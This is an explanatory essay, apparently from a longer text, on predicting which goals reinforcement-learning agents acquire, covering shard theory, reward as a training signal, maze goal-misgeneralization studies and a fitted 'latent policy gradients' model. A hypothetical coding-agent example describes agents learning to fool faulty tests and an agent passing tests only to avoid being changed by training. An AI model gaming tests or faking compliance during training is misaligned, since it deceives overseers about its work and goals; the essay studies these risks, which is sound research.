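Something in the learning process must have led the maze agents to pursue the yellow gem rather than the red line, so someone who understood that process might have predicted the choice. People have tried to make such predictions by asking how many settings of a network's weights produce each goal, what the agent was doing when it received reward, or which goals would have earned the most reward. These arguments can lead to different predictions about the same agent, which makes it possible to test them.

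### Counting the networks that pursue each goal

Training searches a space with one dimension for each of the network's weights. In a network with only three weights, a policy that needs one weight to have an exact value and leaves the other two free fills a surface in that space, while a policy that needs two exact values fills only a line. A search that stops at the first good solution is more likely to reach the surface than the line. If a simple goal needs fewer exact values than a complicated one, training should usually find the simple goal.

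Simplicity could have a large effect on which goal an agent learns. Suppose a simple goal requires three weights to each fall within a particular tenth of their range, and a more complex goal requires five. A random network meets the first requirement one time in 1,000 and the second one time in 100,000. If both goals earn full reward, and training produces successful networks in proportion to how common they are, the agent will learn the simpler goal about 99% of the time.

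In CoinRun, this argument predicts that the agent will run to the end of the level, because it can run right without recognising a coin. The argument also predicts that the agent that collected apples and shields among monsters will learn "collect shields" rather than "collect shields while there are monsters". Both predictions are correct, but they are easy to make now that the results are known.

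Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. At first the agent chopped whatever it could, and it learned to leave some trees alone only later. The simpler behaviour came first, as the argument suggests, but the more complicated behaviour earned more reward in the end, so the two were not equally good solutions.

One objection is that training starts from one point and follows the gradient rather than drawing networks at random, so the result may depend on which useful feature the network can learn fastest. A defender can reply that a large region of parameter space is also easier to reach from most starting points. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much the size of a region matters compared with how quickly the network can learn a feature.

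It is also hard to say what counts as a simple goal. The weights encode a policy, and a goal that takes three words to describe may need a complicated policy. "Get the cheese" is short, but a network that pursues this goal has to find a route through every maze. Someone could train many networks and call the most common goal the simplest, but that would measure the outcome instead of predicting it.

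### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, thinks that many people misunderstand what reward does. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, discusses algorithms such as PPO that adjust the policy directly. In their simplest form, these algorithms change the weights θ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

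Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and the gradient is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. $\hat A$ measures how much better than expected things went after the action, and η is the learning rate. Reward affects the update only through $\hat A$, which sets the size and sign of the change. The network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it can get better at earning reward without representing it.

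Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens whatever helped the robot recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, Turner expects it to carry on tidying, because no update has strengthened a decision to seek reward. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of tidying.

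Turner therefore predicts that most trained agents will not be *reward optimisers*, meaning agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task when they can't have both. Turner accepts that capable agents may also care about reward to a lesser degree.

One objection is that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent tries every action, and that a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

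But Turner accepts that bumping into the button early in training would make the robot more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences. This is sensible advice, but forecasting becomes harder because the robot's goal would depend on what it happened to do early on, which nobody can work out from the reward function alone.

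The essay originally claimed that, in these algorithms, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and now argues that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The difference matters because the gradient changes the weights that would most raise the action's probability, and these may not be the weights that produced the action. For example, a mouse might reach some cheese only because it was heading for the corner, and the update could still strengthen its response to cheese. So even a complete record of why an agent acted as it did would not be enough to tell us what it learned.

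### Shard theory and its many partial goals

David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, describes a research programme that builds on this view of reward. A *shard* is a computation that becomes active in certain situations and influences behaviour. In Udell's example, a baby happens to put a lollipop in his mouth. The sugar triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whichever computations were active shortly before, including one for reaching for bright red discs. If crying later brings a lollipop within reach, the baby learns to cry as well.

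The theory assumes that learning assigns credit imprecisely, so it strengthens many computations at once. It also assumes that real-world tasks come mixed together, so many different features accompany reward. Finally, a shard can respond only to features that the network represents. An agent of limited ability should therefore acquire many proxy goals, one for every feature that it can represent and that led to some extra reward. Random twitches should fade because they don't reliably lead to reward.

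Unlike the simplicity argument, which predicts one goal, shard theory predicts that a mouse trained with cheese near the top right corner of a maze will be drawn both to the corner and to cheese, and that the situation will determine which it pursues.

Critics object that shard theory makes no quantitative predictions. It has no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a network and no formula for how shards combine. This lets someone fit the theory to any result, by saying that the cheese shard was stronger if the mouse goes to the cheese and weaker if it goes to the corner.

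*Shard Theory* concedes much of this. It says that most of the work remains to be done, and estimates that the attempt will probably fail. It also has no good explanation of how people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes.

Still, a fairly simple network that trained on mixed cues and then pursued exactly one goal everywhere would be evidence against the theory. This test doesn't work for more capable agents, because Udell expects clever shards to bargain with each other until the agent behaves roughly as if it were maximising a single blended goal.

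### Which goals would have earned more reward

A forecaster using a selection argument mostly ignores how the network works inside and assumes that computations gain influence if they lead to highly rewarded actions and lose it otherwise. The forecaster traces how the agent's actions lead to reward and asks which goals would produce high-scoring actions. When several goals score equally well, the forecaster has to rely on how likely each one was to begin with.

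In a hypothetical example, a coding agent writes a program and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes every test. In 5% of tasks, the tests are faulty, so a correct program fails but a program written to fool the tests passes. The agent can have one of three goals, with the starting shares below. In this example, each round of training multiplies each goal's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

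| Goal | Average reward | Share at the start | Share after 45 rounds | Share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asked | 0.95 | 90% | 47% | 5% |
| Make the tests pass | 1.00 | 9% | 47% | 85% |
| Obtain reward | 1.00 | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Faulty tests in one task out of 20 are enough to make the most likely goal the least likely. By the same calculation, if the designers repaired the tests before training, the shares would stay at 90%, 9% and 1%.

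But making the tests pass remains nine times as likely as obtaining reward, however long training lasts, because the two goals lead to the same actions and selection doesn't favor either one. The ratio comes entirely from the assumed starting shares. An agent with some unrelated long-term goal might also pass every test, if it expected that failing would lead training to change it. To compare how likely these goals are, the forecaster needs a different argument, perhaps about simplicity or about what the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

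People sometimes skip this step and argue that, because training selects for high reward, it will produce agents that seek reward. Turner objects that this conclusion is far too strong. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red object, then training selects just as hard for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people who care mainly about that.

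Selection also can't favour behaviour that the agent never tries in training, as the delivery robot's short pilot runs illustrate.

The best reply is that training on a broad mix of tasks removes proxies. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets cannot succeed at both by going to red squares, while seeking reward works for every task. Turner agrees that such a mix might strengthen reward-seeking, but points out that each task selects just as strongly for doing that task. So the disagreement is partly about whether training on many tasks produces one general goal or a collection of specific ones. The answer also depends on the network's inductive bias, which is treated as given in selection arguments.

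### Why the maze agents preferred colour to shape

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why agents preferred the yellow gem. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

They first found an unintended difference between the lines and gems in the original experiment. The agent sees a shrunken version of the screen, and the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference, switched to pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. Training an agent then took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

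Researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed. A capable agent reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape would not produce this result.

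The explanation lies in how the network receives images, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
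| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green colour channel. If it learns to use green, it can't see a red line, so given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. If we offer the same agent a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both and may choose the line because that shape is more familiar. Whether it seems to care about colour or shape depends on which objects we use to test it.

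To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on a plain black background. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56), so the channel explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if shape mattered most to it and colour second.

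The simplicity argument fits these results fairly well. A network receives colour directly but has to learn to recognise shapes, so the argument favours colour. Since red and green are about equally simple to use on a black background, it also suggests that agents trained with different seeds should split between them. Shard theory fits the agents that used both channels, but it doesn't explain why others relied on just one. The selection argument can't distinguish between these agents, because they all earned the same reward in training.

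None of the arguments would have led a forecaster who didn't know about the channels to the right answer, because "yellow" and "line" were the wrong features to reason about. The textured backgrounds in the first experiment also seem to have mattered, since the preferences for red and green lines over the gem became much more alike once the researchers removed the textures.

Some agents were also very unusual. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in a single channel. The researchers searched their results for oddities in many ways, so it isn't surprising that they found some. But each agent faced 1,000 levels per pair, so such extreme behaviour was unlikely to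 be a fluke of testing. A forecast that is right about the typical agent may therefore be wrong about roughly one agent in 500.

### Forecasting the mouse that sometimes ignores cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was at a random spot in the 5 by 5 area at the top right of the maze, and the mouse learned to reach it reliably. The researchers wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere.

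Before the results were published, TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* described the training and asked readers to forecast the findings by giving probabilities. Many of the questions concerned the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split.

Mini and colleagues then studied about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. To predict which ones, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The formula predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the mazes left out of the fit.

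The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even when the researchers controlled for the walking distance. This is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls. If it valued cheese and simply discounted it for delay, only the walking distance should matter. The result suggests that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close.

The table compares some of the readers' forecasts with the findings.

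| Question | Readers' probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | Yes |
| The network has several goals that depend on context, rather than a single goal or something stranger | 15%, 20%, 60% | Yes, in the team's view |
| Some influences on decisions are easy to identify inside the network | 50%, 65%, 90%, 90% | Yes |
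| Cheese closer to the corner attracts the mouse more | 90% | Yes |
| Cheese closer to the decision square in a straight line attracts it more | 70% | Yes |
| Cheese closer to the decision square on foot attracts it more | 73% | Yes |

The *Brier score* is one way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. One reader who made all three forecasts about distance averaged about 0.06, which is very good, although three related questions are too few to be strong evidence of skill.

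The clearest failure was one reader's 80% forecast that the network would have a single goal. Two other readers gave "something stranger" probabilities of 70% and 99%, and the team judged those forecasts wrong too. But the team was testing its own theory, and one reader refused to forecast what it would conclude. "Something stranger" may have been partly right, because in some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

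Several readers also expected the corner to matter more than the cheese. One thought the mouse would take the cheese only if it was reasonably close to the corner, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 71.4%. Another suggested that the mouse might go to cheese within five squares and ignore cheese farther away. With such a sharp cut-off, a formula that includes distance would probably have been right much more often than 82.4% of the time.

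The team also got some predictions wrong. In an early analysis, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner area, the opposite of what the team had expected. The reader who did well on the other distances had given the team's expectation only a 40% chance. The effect does not appear in the main analysis of the later paper, which kept only features that were robust across several analyses.

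### Looking for the goals inside the network

The researchers also looked for the goals inside the network. The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the screen. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese.

They tested whether these channels affect the mouse's decisions by replacing their values with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry information about where the cheese is, and a little about something else.

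Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the mouse to a chosen place. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels at once, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal, but the edits may only change where the network detects cheese, not its goals. One reader had anticipated this problem when asked whether some influences would be easy to identify, and answered 99% if detecting the cheese counted and 15% for something close to the network's output. The channels lie about halfway between cheese detection and the output, so this forecast is hard to score.

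### What it would take to score the arguments

Shard theory did best in the cheese maze. Before the project began, Turner used it to predict that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after allowing for the walking distance. The simplicity argument seems to predict the wrong result, since "get the cheese" is a single goal that earns full reward and is shorter to describe than any mixture of goals. Its defenders could answer that a local response to nearby cheese is simpler for this kind of network, but they would have to say so before seeing the results.

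Even so, Turner's success is only modest evidence for shard theory. One of the readers also predicted that the straight-line distance would matter, but argued from the architecture. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, which should make "go to nearby cheese" easy to learn anywhere in the maze. Because both arguments lead to the same prediction, the experiment doesn't support one over the other.

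The forecasts that did well also mostly predicted the direction of an effect, such as whether a shorter distance makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese. Neither shard theory nor the simplicity argument gave the share of mazes in which it would take the cheese. The baseline of predicting that the mouse will do what it did in training, if that means going to the corner, is right in at most 28.6% of the mazes with a decision square. The formula that was right 82.4% of the time isn't a forecast from the setup, because the researchers fitted it to the trained mouse's behaviour.

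Selection arguments can produce numerical forecasts when goals earn different amounts of reward, as they did for the coding agent, but they require estimates of the starting shares and the speed of selection. Shard theory would similarly need a rule for how much each reward strengthens each drive. Researchers could estimate these quantities from earlier training runs, as fitted models such as latent policy gradients do, and then test the forecasts on agents that nobody has trained yet.

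## Predicting preferences from training history with a fitted model

*Latent policy gradients* is a method that uses the goals an agent trained on, and their order, to predict how strongly the agent will be drawn to other objects. It contains constants that could not be derived from theory, so its developers estimated them from the choices of 298 trained agents.

The order of the goals could matter because each stage of training starts from whatever the earlier stages produced. The forecast therefore has to cover the agent's whole *training pipeline*, the sequence of its training stages. The researchers say they studied the question in mazes mainly because language models also learn in several stages.

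### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

The agents learned to find objects in mazes on an 8 by 8 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall, and the researchers discarded any maze with open cells the agent could not reach. The agent and the goal started in random open cells, so no agent could succeed by heading for a fixed corner, as some of the earlier maze agents did.

Every object had a colour and a shape. The 12 possible goals in training combined black, red or blue with a cross, plus, diamond or ring. The tests added the colour green and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, for 24 objects in all.

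Each agent trained with PPO for one or two stages of 3 million steps each. In some pipelines, the maze also contained a *distractor*, a second object that was not the goal.

The researchers tested every trained agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. They put each pair in a maze and recorded how often the agent reached each object and how often it reached neither. Many of these pairs distinguish between goals that training did not. For example, an agent trained on red crosses might face a red ring and a blue cross, and its choice shows whether it relies more on colour or on shape.

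### Whether the agents' preferences are coherent

An agent's choices might not reflect a consistent set of preferences. For example, it could choose a red cross over a blue ring, the blue ring over a black diamond, and the black diamond over the red cross. No ranking of the three objects would predict all three choices.

To check for this, the researchers gave each object an Elo score for each agent, treating each choice as a match won by the object the agent chose. They included "neither" as an extra competitor with its score fixed at zero, so an object scores below zero if the agent is more likely to ignore it than to go to it.

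Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures exclude near ties, where the agent's rates of reaching the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

So 24 scores can mostly replace 276 separate choices, even though most of the objects were new to the agent. This makes forecasting easier, but the scores come from about 207 of the same agent's choices, so someone has to train and test the agent first. Predicting the scores from the pipeline alone is harder.

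### What the agents came to value

The agents ignored most objects, though those trained on goals with more colours and shapes pursued more objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was an agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape, probably because the walls were black too.

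The simplicity argument favours colour, so we might expect the opposite result. The researchers point to earlier evidence that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape. But the preference varied with the random seed in the experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, so I would treat the result as specific to these small pictures and this network until someone repeats it elsewhere.

When agents are trained in two stages, values from the first stage persist. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, which the second stage never rewarded. The researchers checked this across all the two-stage pipelines without distractors. They compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature, such as being blue, with agents whose pipeline differed only in the colour of the first goal. Features that appeared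 only in the first goal ended up with much higher scores than in the comparison agents.

Existing values can also inhibit new ones. An agent that learned to find one red object and then trained on red crosses developed a stronger preference for red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that trained on red crosses from the start. On average, the same happened whenever the two goals shared a feature. In those cases, reversing the order of the stages often changed the final preferences considerably, but it made little difference when the goals had no feature in common.

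The training curves suggest a reason. An agent's return often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some pipelines it did not fall, because the agent already preferred a feature of the new goal. For example, an agent that already goes to anything red will reach red crosses without learning what a cross is. Its rewards are about as high as expected, so PPO changes the policy very little.

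### How the method works

Latent policy gradients replaces the real network, which has 4.8 million weights, with an imaginary agent that has ten adjustable numbers, called *latent variables* and written $w$. The forecast for one pipeline takes five steps.

1. Describe each object by a list of ten features, $\phi$, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else.
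2. Set all ten latent variables to the same starting value, $w_0$.
3. Calculate the value of the current goal, $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. Here $S$ is the *saliency matrix*, a table of constants that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature.
4. Simulate the training stage by adjusting $w$ in 100 small steps, each of which makes the imaginary agent more likely to reach the goal. If there is another stage, carry $w$ over and repeat from step 3 with the new goal.
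5. Use the final $w$ to calculate the values of any two test objects, and convert these values into probabilities.

The conversion in step 5 uses a logistic rule. If the two objects have values $v_a$ and $v_b$, then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

and the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. With only one object in the maze, the rule reduces to $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. An object with a value of 0 then attracts the agent half the time, and one with a value of 2 attracts it 88% of the time.

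In step 4, the imaginary agent doesn't simply maximise its chance $p$ of reaching the goal, because $v$ would then grow without limit. It maximises

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $h$ is entropy, which is highest when $p$ is a half. The constant $\tau$ (tau) sets how much weight entropy gets. Without a distractor, the direction of steepest improvement is

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

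The first factor reaches zero when $v = 1/\tau$, so training stops there. The latent variables also move only in the direction $S^{\top}\phi$, which depends on the goal and not on what the agent has learned so far. From these two facts one can calculate where a long enough stage ends:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Geometrically, the settings of $w$ that give the goal its target value of $1/\tau$ form a flat surface in ten-dimensional space. Training moves $w$ to the nearest point on that surface, which is called a projection. Each later stage projects the result onto another surface. A projection changes only what it must to reach the surface, which is why early values persist.

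Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide independent evidence in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning makes small changes of this kind. They trained language models and a simulated robot on new tasks. Among the policies that solved a task, reinforcement learning favoured those close to the original policy, even without a penalty for moving away. They measured closeness by KL divergence between policies rather than distance between latent variables, so their result supports the general idea but not this particular formula.

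### Training on a red cross and then a red ring

Suppose $S$ is the identity matrix, so every feature is equally salient and none affects any other. Let all the latent variables start at zero and the target value be 4, so $\tau$ is 0.25.

The agent first trains on a red cross, whose value has to rise from 0 to 4. The two features share the increase equally, so red and cross each end at 2.

Next, the imaginary agent trains on a red ring. Ring starts with a value of 0, but red already has a value of 2, so the agent reaches red rings 88% of the time before this second stage begins. Their combined value is 2 points below the target, and training splits those points equally between red and ring. This leaves red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. If the agent had trained only on red rings, ring would have a value of 2.

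If this agent is then offered a black cross and a black ring, the cross is worth 2 and the ring is worth 1, because black adds nothing. Among episodes where it reaches one of them, the agent chooses the cross with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73, even though it trained on the ring most recently. If we reverse the stages, it prefers the ring by the same margin. But if the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features end with a value of 2 in either order.

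The calculation reproduces persistence, inhibition and the dependence on order. In the model, inhibition arises because the features of a goal compete for whatever value is still missing. The researchers note the resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn which signals predict an event. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that is later paired with the tone, an effect psychologists call *blocking*. *PALMS* (2026), which describes software for simulating such theories, attributes blocking in the Rescorla–Wagner model to competition between signals for associative strength.

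The competition depends on a rule that corrects errors. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) analyses linear transformers, a simplified kind of neural network, and proves that blocking is exactly zero if every trial strengthens an association by the same amount. Blocking does occur if each trial adds only the strength that is still missing.

In the *PALMS* simulations, blocking appeared to weaken when the added signal was more salient. Latent policy gradients has the same property. If the ring shape is twice as salient as red, its share of the missing value is four times red's share, because saliency affects both how fast the latent variable moves and how much it counts. In the example, ring would then end at 1.6 instead of 1.

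The formula also suggests that a developer who wants an agent to lose an early goal should include that goal in later training as something that earns no reward. Without a distractor, nothing in the second stage lowers the value of crosses, because the agent gains nothing by ignoring crosses when the maze has none. If the maze contains a black cross as a distractor, the agent loses a chance to reach the goal each time it visits the cross, and the update then lowers the values of black and cross.

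### The fitted constants

The method has 57 hyperparameters, which are the same for every agent. Of these, 55 are the entries on and above the diagonal of the ten-by-ten saliency matrix. The researchers set the entries below the diagonal to zero because rotating the latent variables would leave all predictions unchanged, so a full matrix would contain redundant numbers. The other two hyperparameters are $\tau$ and the starting value $w_0$. The researchers fitted all 57 by minimizing the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices over about 82,000 combinations of an agent and a pair of objects.

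The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a target value of 1.43. A fully trained imaginary agent therefore reaches a lone goal about 81% of the time. With the fitted matrix, the starting value of −0.372 means that an untrained agent would reach a red cross about 20% of the time.

The matrix $SS^{\top}$ is easier to interpret than $S$. Its diagonal gives the strength of each feature, which is 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. The other entries describe how training on one feature affects the value of another. One can use both to work out how a goal's features share the value that training adds:

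| Training goal | Share added to the colour | Share added to the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |

These shares match the examples above, in which the agent trained on red crosses gave more weight to shape and the one trained on red diamonds gave more weight to colour.

The entry for diamond and circle is positive and fairly large. By the same calculation, training on red diamonds raises the value of circles by about 40% as much as the value of diamonds, although no agent trained on a circle. The network may not distinguish the two shapes well when each fits into 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers could fit this entry only by observing how trained agents responded to circles, so the model can't make the same prediction for a new shape such as a star or a triangle, which has no row in the matrix.

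### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers evaluated the method in four ways. They fitted it to all the data, they fitted it to three quarters of the pipelines and predicted the remaining quarter, they fitted it to one-stage pipelines and predicted two-stage ones, and they fitted it to pipelines without distractors and predicted those with them. They compared it with four altered versions:

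- *Simultaneous* ignores the order of the stages.
- *Quadratic* adds values for pairs of features, such as being both red and a cross, but does not let training on one feature affect another.
- *Diagonal* keeps the ten single features and also removes the effects of one feature on another.
- *Memoryless* uses only the last stage.

The table gives the average KL divergence between observed and predicted choices, so lower is better. The random baseline assigns a probability of one third to each object and to "neither". The last two rows are lower bounds from fitting values directly to each agent's own choices, so they apply only to the first evaluation.

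| Model | Constants | All data | Held-out pipelines | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Simultaneous | 57 | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Quadratic | 67 | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| Diagonal | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Memoryless | 57 | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
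| Random baseline | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |
| Bound: one value per agent and feature | 2,980 | 0.1247 | – | – | – |
| Bound: one value per agent and object | 7,152 | 0.0921 | – | – | – |

The held-out column is the closest to a real forecast, because the method predicts agents that were not used in the fitting. The loss on these agents is 58% below the random baseline and barely higher than on the full data, so overfitting is not a serious concern. On the full data, a model that adds up feature values could reduce the loss by at most 66%, even with access to each agent's choices.

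The method picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near ties. Scores fitted to each agent's own behaviour did so in 89.73%, but the comparison slightly favours the method because its accuracy was measured on the full data and theirs on held-out pairs. If we first drop the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the method's accuracy falls to 79.03%, probably because this adds many pairs where the agent seldom reached either one.

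The predicted probabilities are less accurate than the rankings. On average, about 20% of episodes would need a different outcome for the observed shares to match the predicted ones, compared with 37% for the random baseline.

That baseline, which gives each outcome a probability of one third, is also easy to beat. The agents ignored most objects, so a forecaster would do better by always predicting the average rates of reaching an object and of reaching neither. A forecaster could also assume that agents like objects that resemble their past goals. The diagonal version is close to that assumption, and with 12 constants it achieves 88% of the full model's improvement on held-out pipelines.

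### How much the order of training matters

The simultaneous version does almost as well as the full model. Its loss on held-out pipelines is 0.0022 higher, which is less than the standard error of either figure (about 0.003). This seems odd if order changes what agents learn, because the simultaneous version ignores order.

The example with the red cross and the red ring helps to explain this. Each version gives different final values:

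| Version | Red | Cross | Ring | Chance of choosing a black cross over a black ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Simultaneous | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Memoryless | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |

The simultaneous version treats the two shapes alike, but it gives the cross some value, so its error is much smaller than the memoryless version's if the full model is right. It makes nearly the same predictions as the full model when the two goals share no feature or when there is only one stage. The goals in an agent's history therefore matter more than their order.

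The transfer from one stage to two is a sharper test. A single stage has no order, so the two versions should get the same constants when fitted to one-stage pipelines. Any difference in their forecasts for two-stage pipelines then comes from how they treat order. The losses are 0.1851 and 0.2018, a gap about eight times as large as on held-out pipelines. I find this more convincing than the other columns, although the researchers conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not fully describe the effects of order.

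### Other pipelines, features and seeds

All the evidence comes from one algorithm, one network architecture and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. The researchers suggest trying DQN and other methods that learn action values, as well as pipelines with more stages. They mention loss of plasticity as another possible cause of persistence and inhibition. Much longer training might weaken both effects. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

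A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose the features by hand. They built the objects from colours and shapes, and described them to the model in the same terms. Outside such an experiment, a forecaster has to guess which features the network will use, and could easily leave out one that matters, as the colour channels did for the agents trained on a yellow line.

Adding up the values of features may also be too simple. An agent could value red crosses far more than its values for red and for crosses would suggest. The quadratic version allows for this by including pairs of features. It did worse than the full model, but it also lacked the effects of one feature on another, so that comparison doesn't show whether combinations matter. The diagonal version is a fairer comparison because it lacks those effects too. The quadratic version had a lower loss on held-out pipelines than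 the diagonal version (0.1637 versus 0.1786), which suggests that some combinations do matter.

Finally, the researchers trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having many similar pipelines partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for averages, such as how much agents value a feature of their first goal, because random differences tend to cancel out over many agents, but it doesn't help with individual agents. If two agents with the same pipeline can end up with different preferences, no forecast based only on the pipeline can be right about both, so some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Training several agents on each pipeline would show how much.

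## Allowing for random seeds, self-generated data and changing networks

Running the same training code with different seeds produces different agents. The seed determines the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions and, in many environments, the levels it encounters. Even a fixed seed may not remove all the randomness, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. A forecaster who knows only the setup therefore needs to know how much the resulting agents vary. Most of the evidence concerns their returns, since few researchers have measured differences in what agents prefer.

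### How much the return varies between seeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the predecessor of PPO, to train ten agents on HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo running task, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016), so a reader could have mistaken them for the results of two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this result is better evidence that such a difference can occur than of how often it does.

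The spread depends on the task and the algorithm. The table gives average returns and their 95% confidence intervals from the same study, with five runs per entry. Like SAC, DDPG is an actor-critic algorithm that reuses old data.

| Task | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
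| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |

PPO's average return is uncertain by about 5% in Hopper and by 37% in HalfCheetah, so a forecaster can't assume that the spread measured in one task holds in another. These figures are for the average of five agents, and single agents vary about 2.2 (√5) times as much.

The average return across seeds can also hide differences in behaviour. In Swimmer, an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without really swimming. In Hopper, it can earn about 1,000 by staying upright until time runs out. If half the seeds produced agents that hop and earn 3,000, and half produced agents that stand still and earn 1,000, the average would be 2,000, which is not typical of either group.

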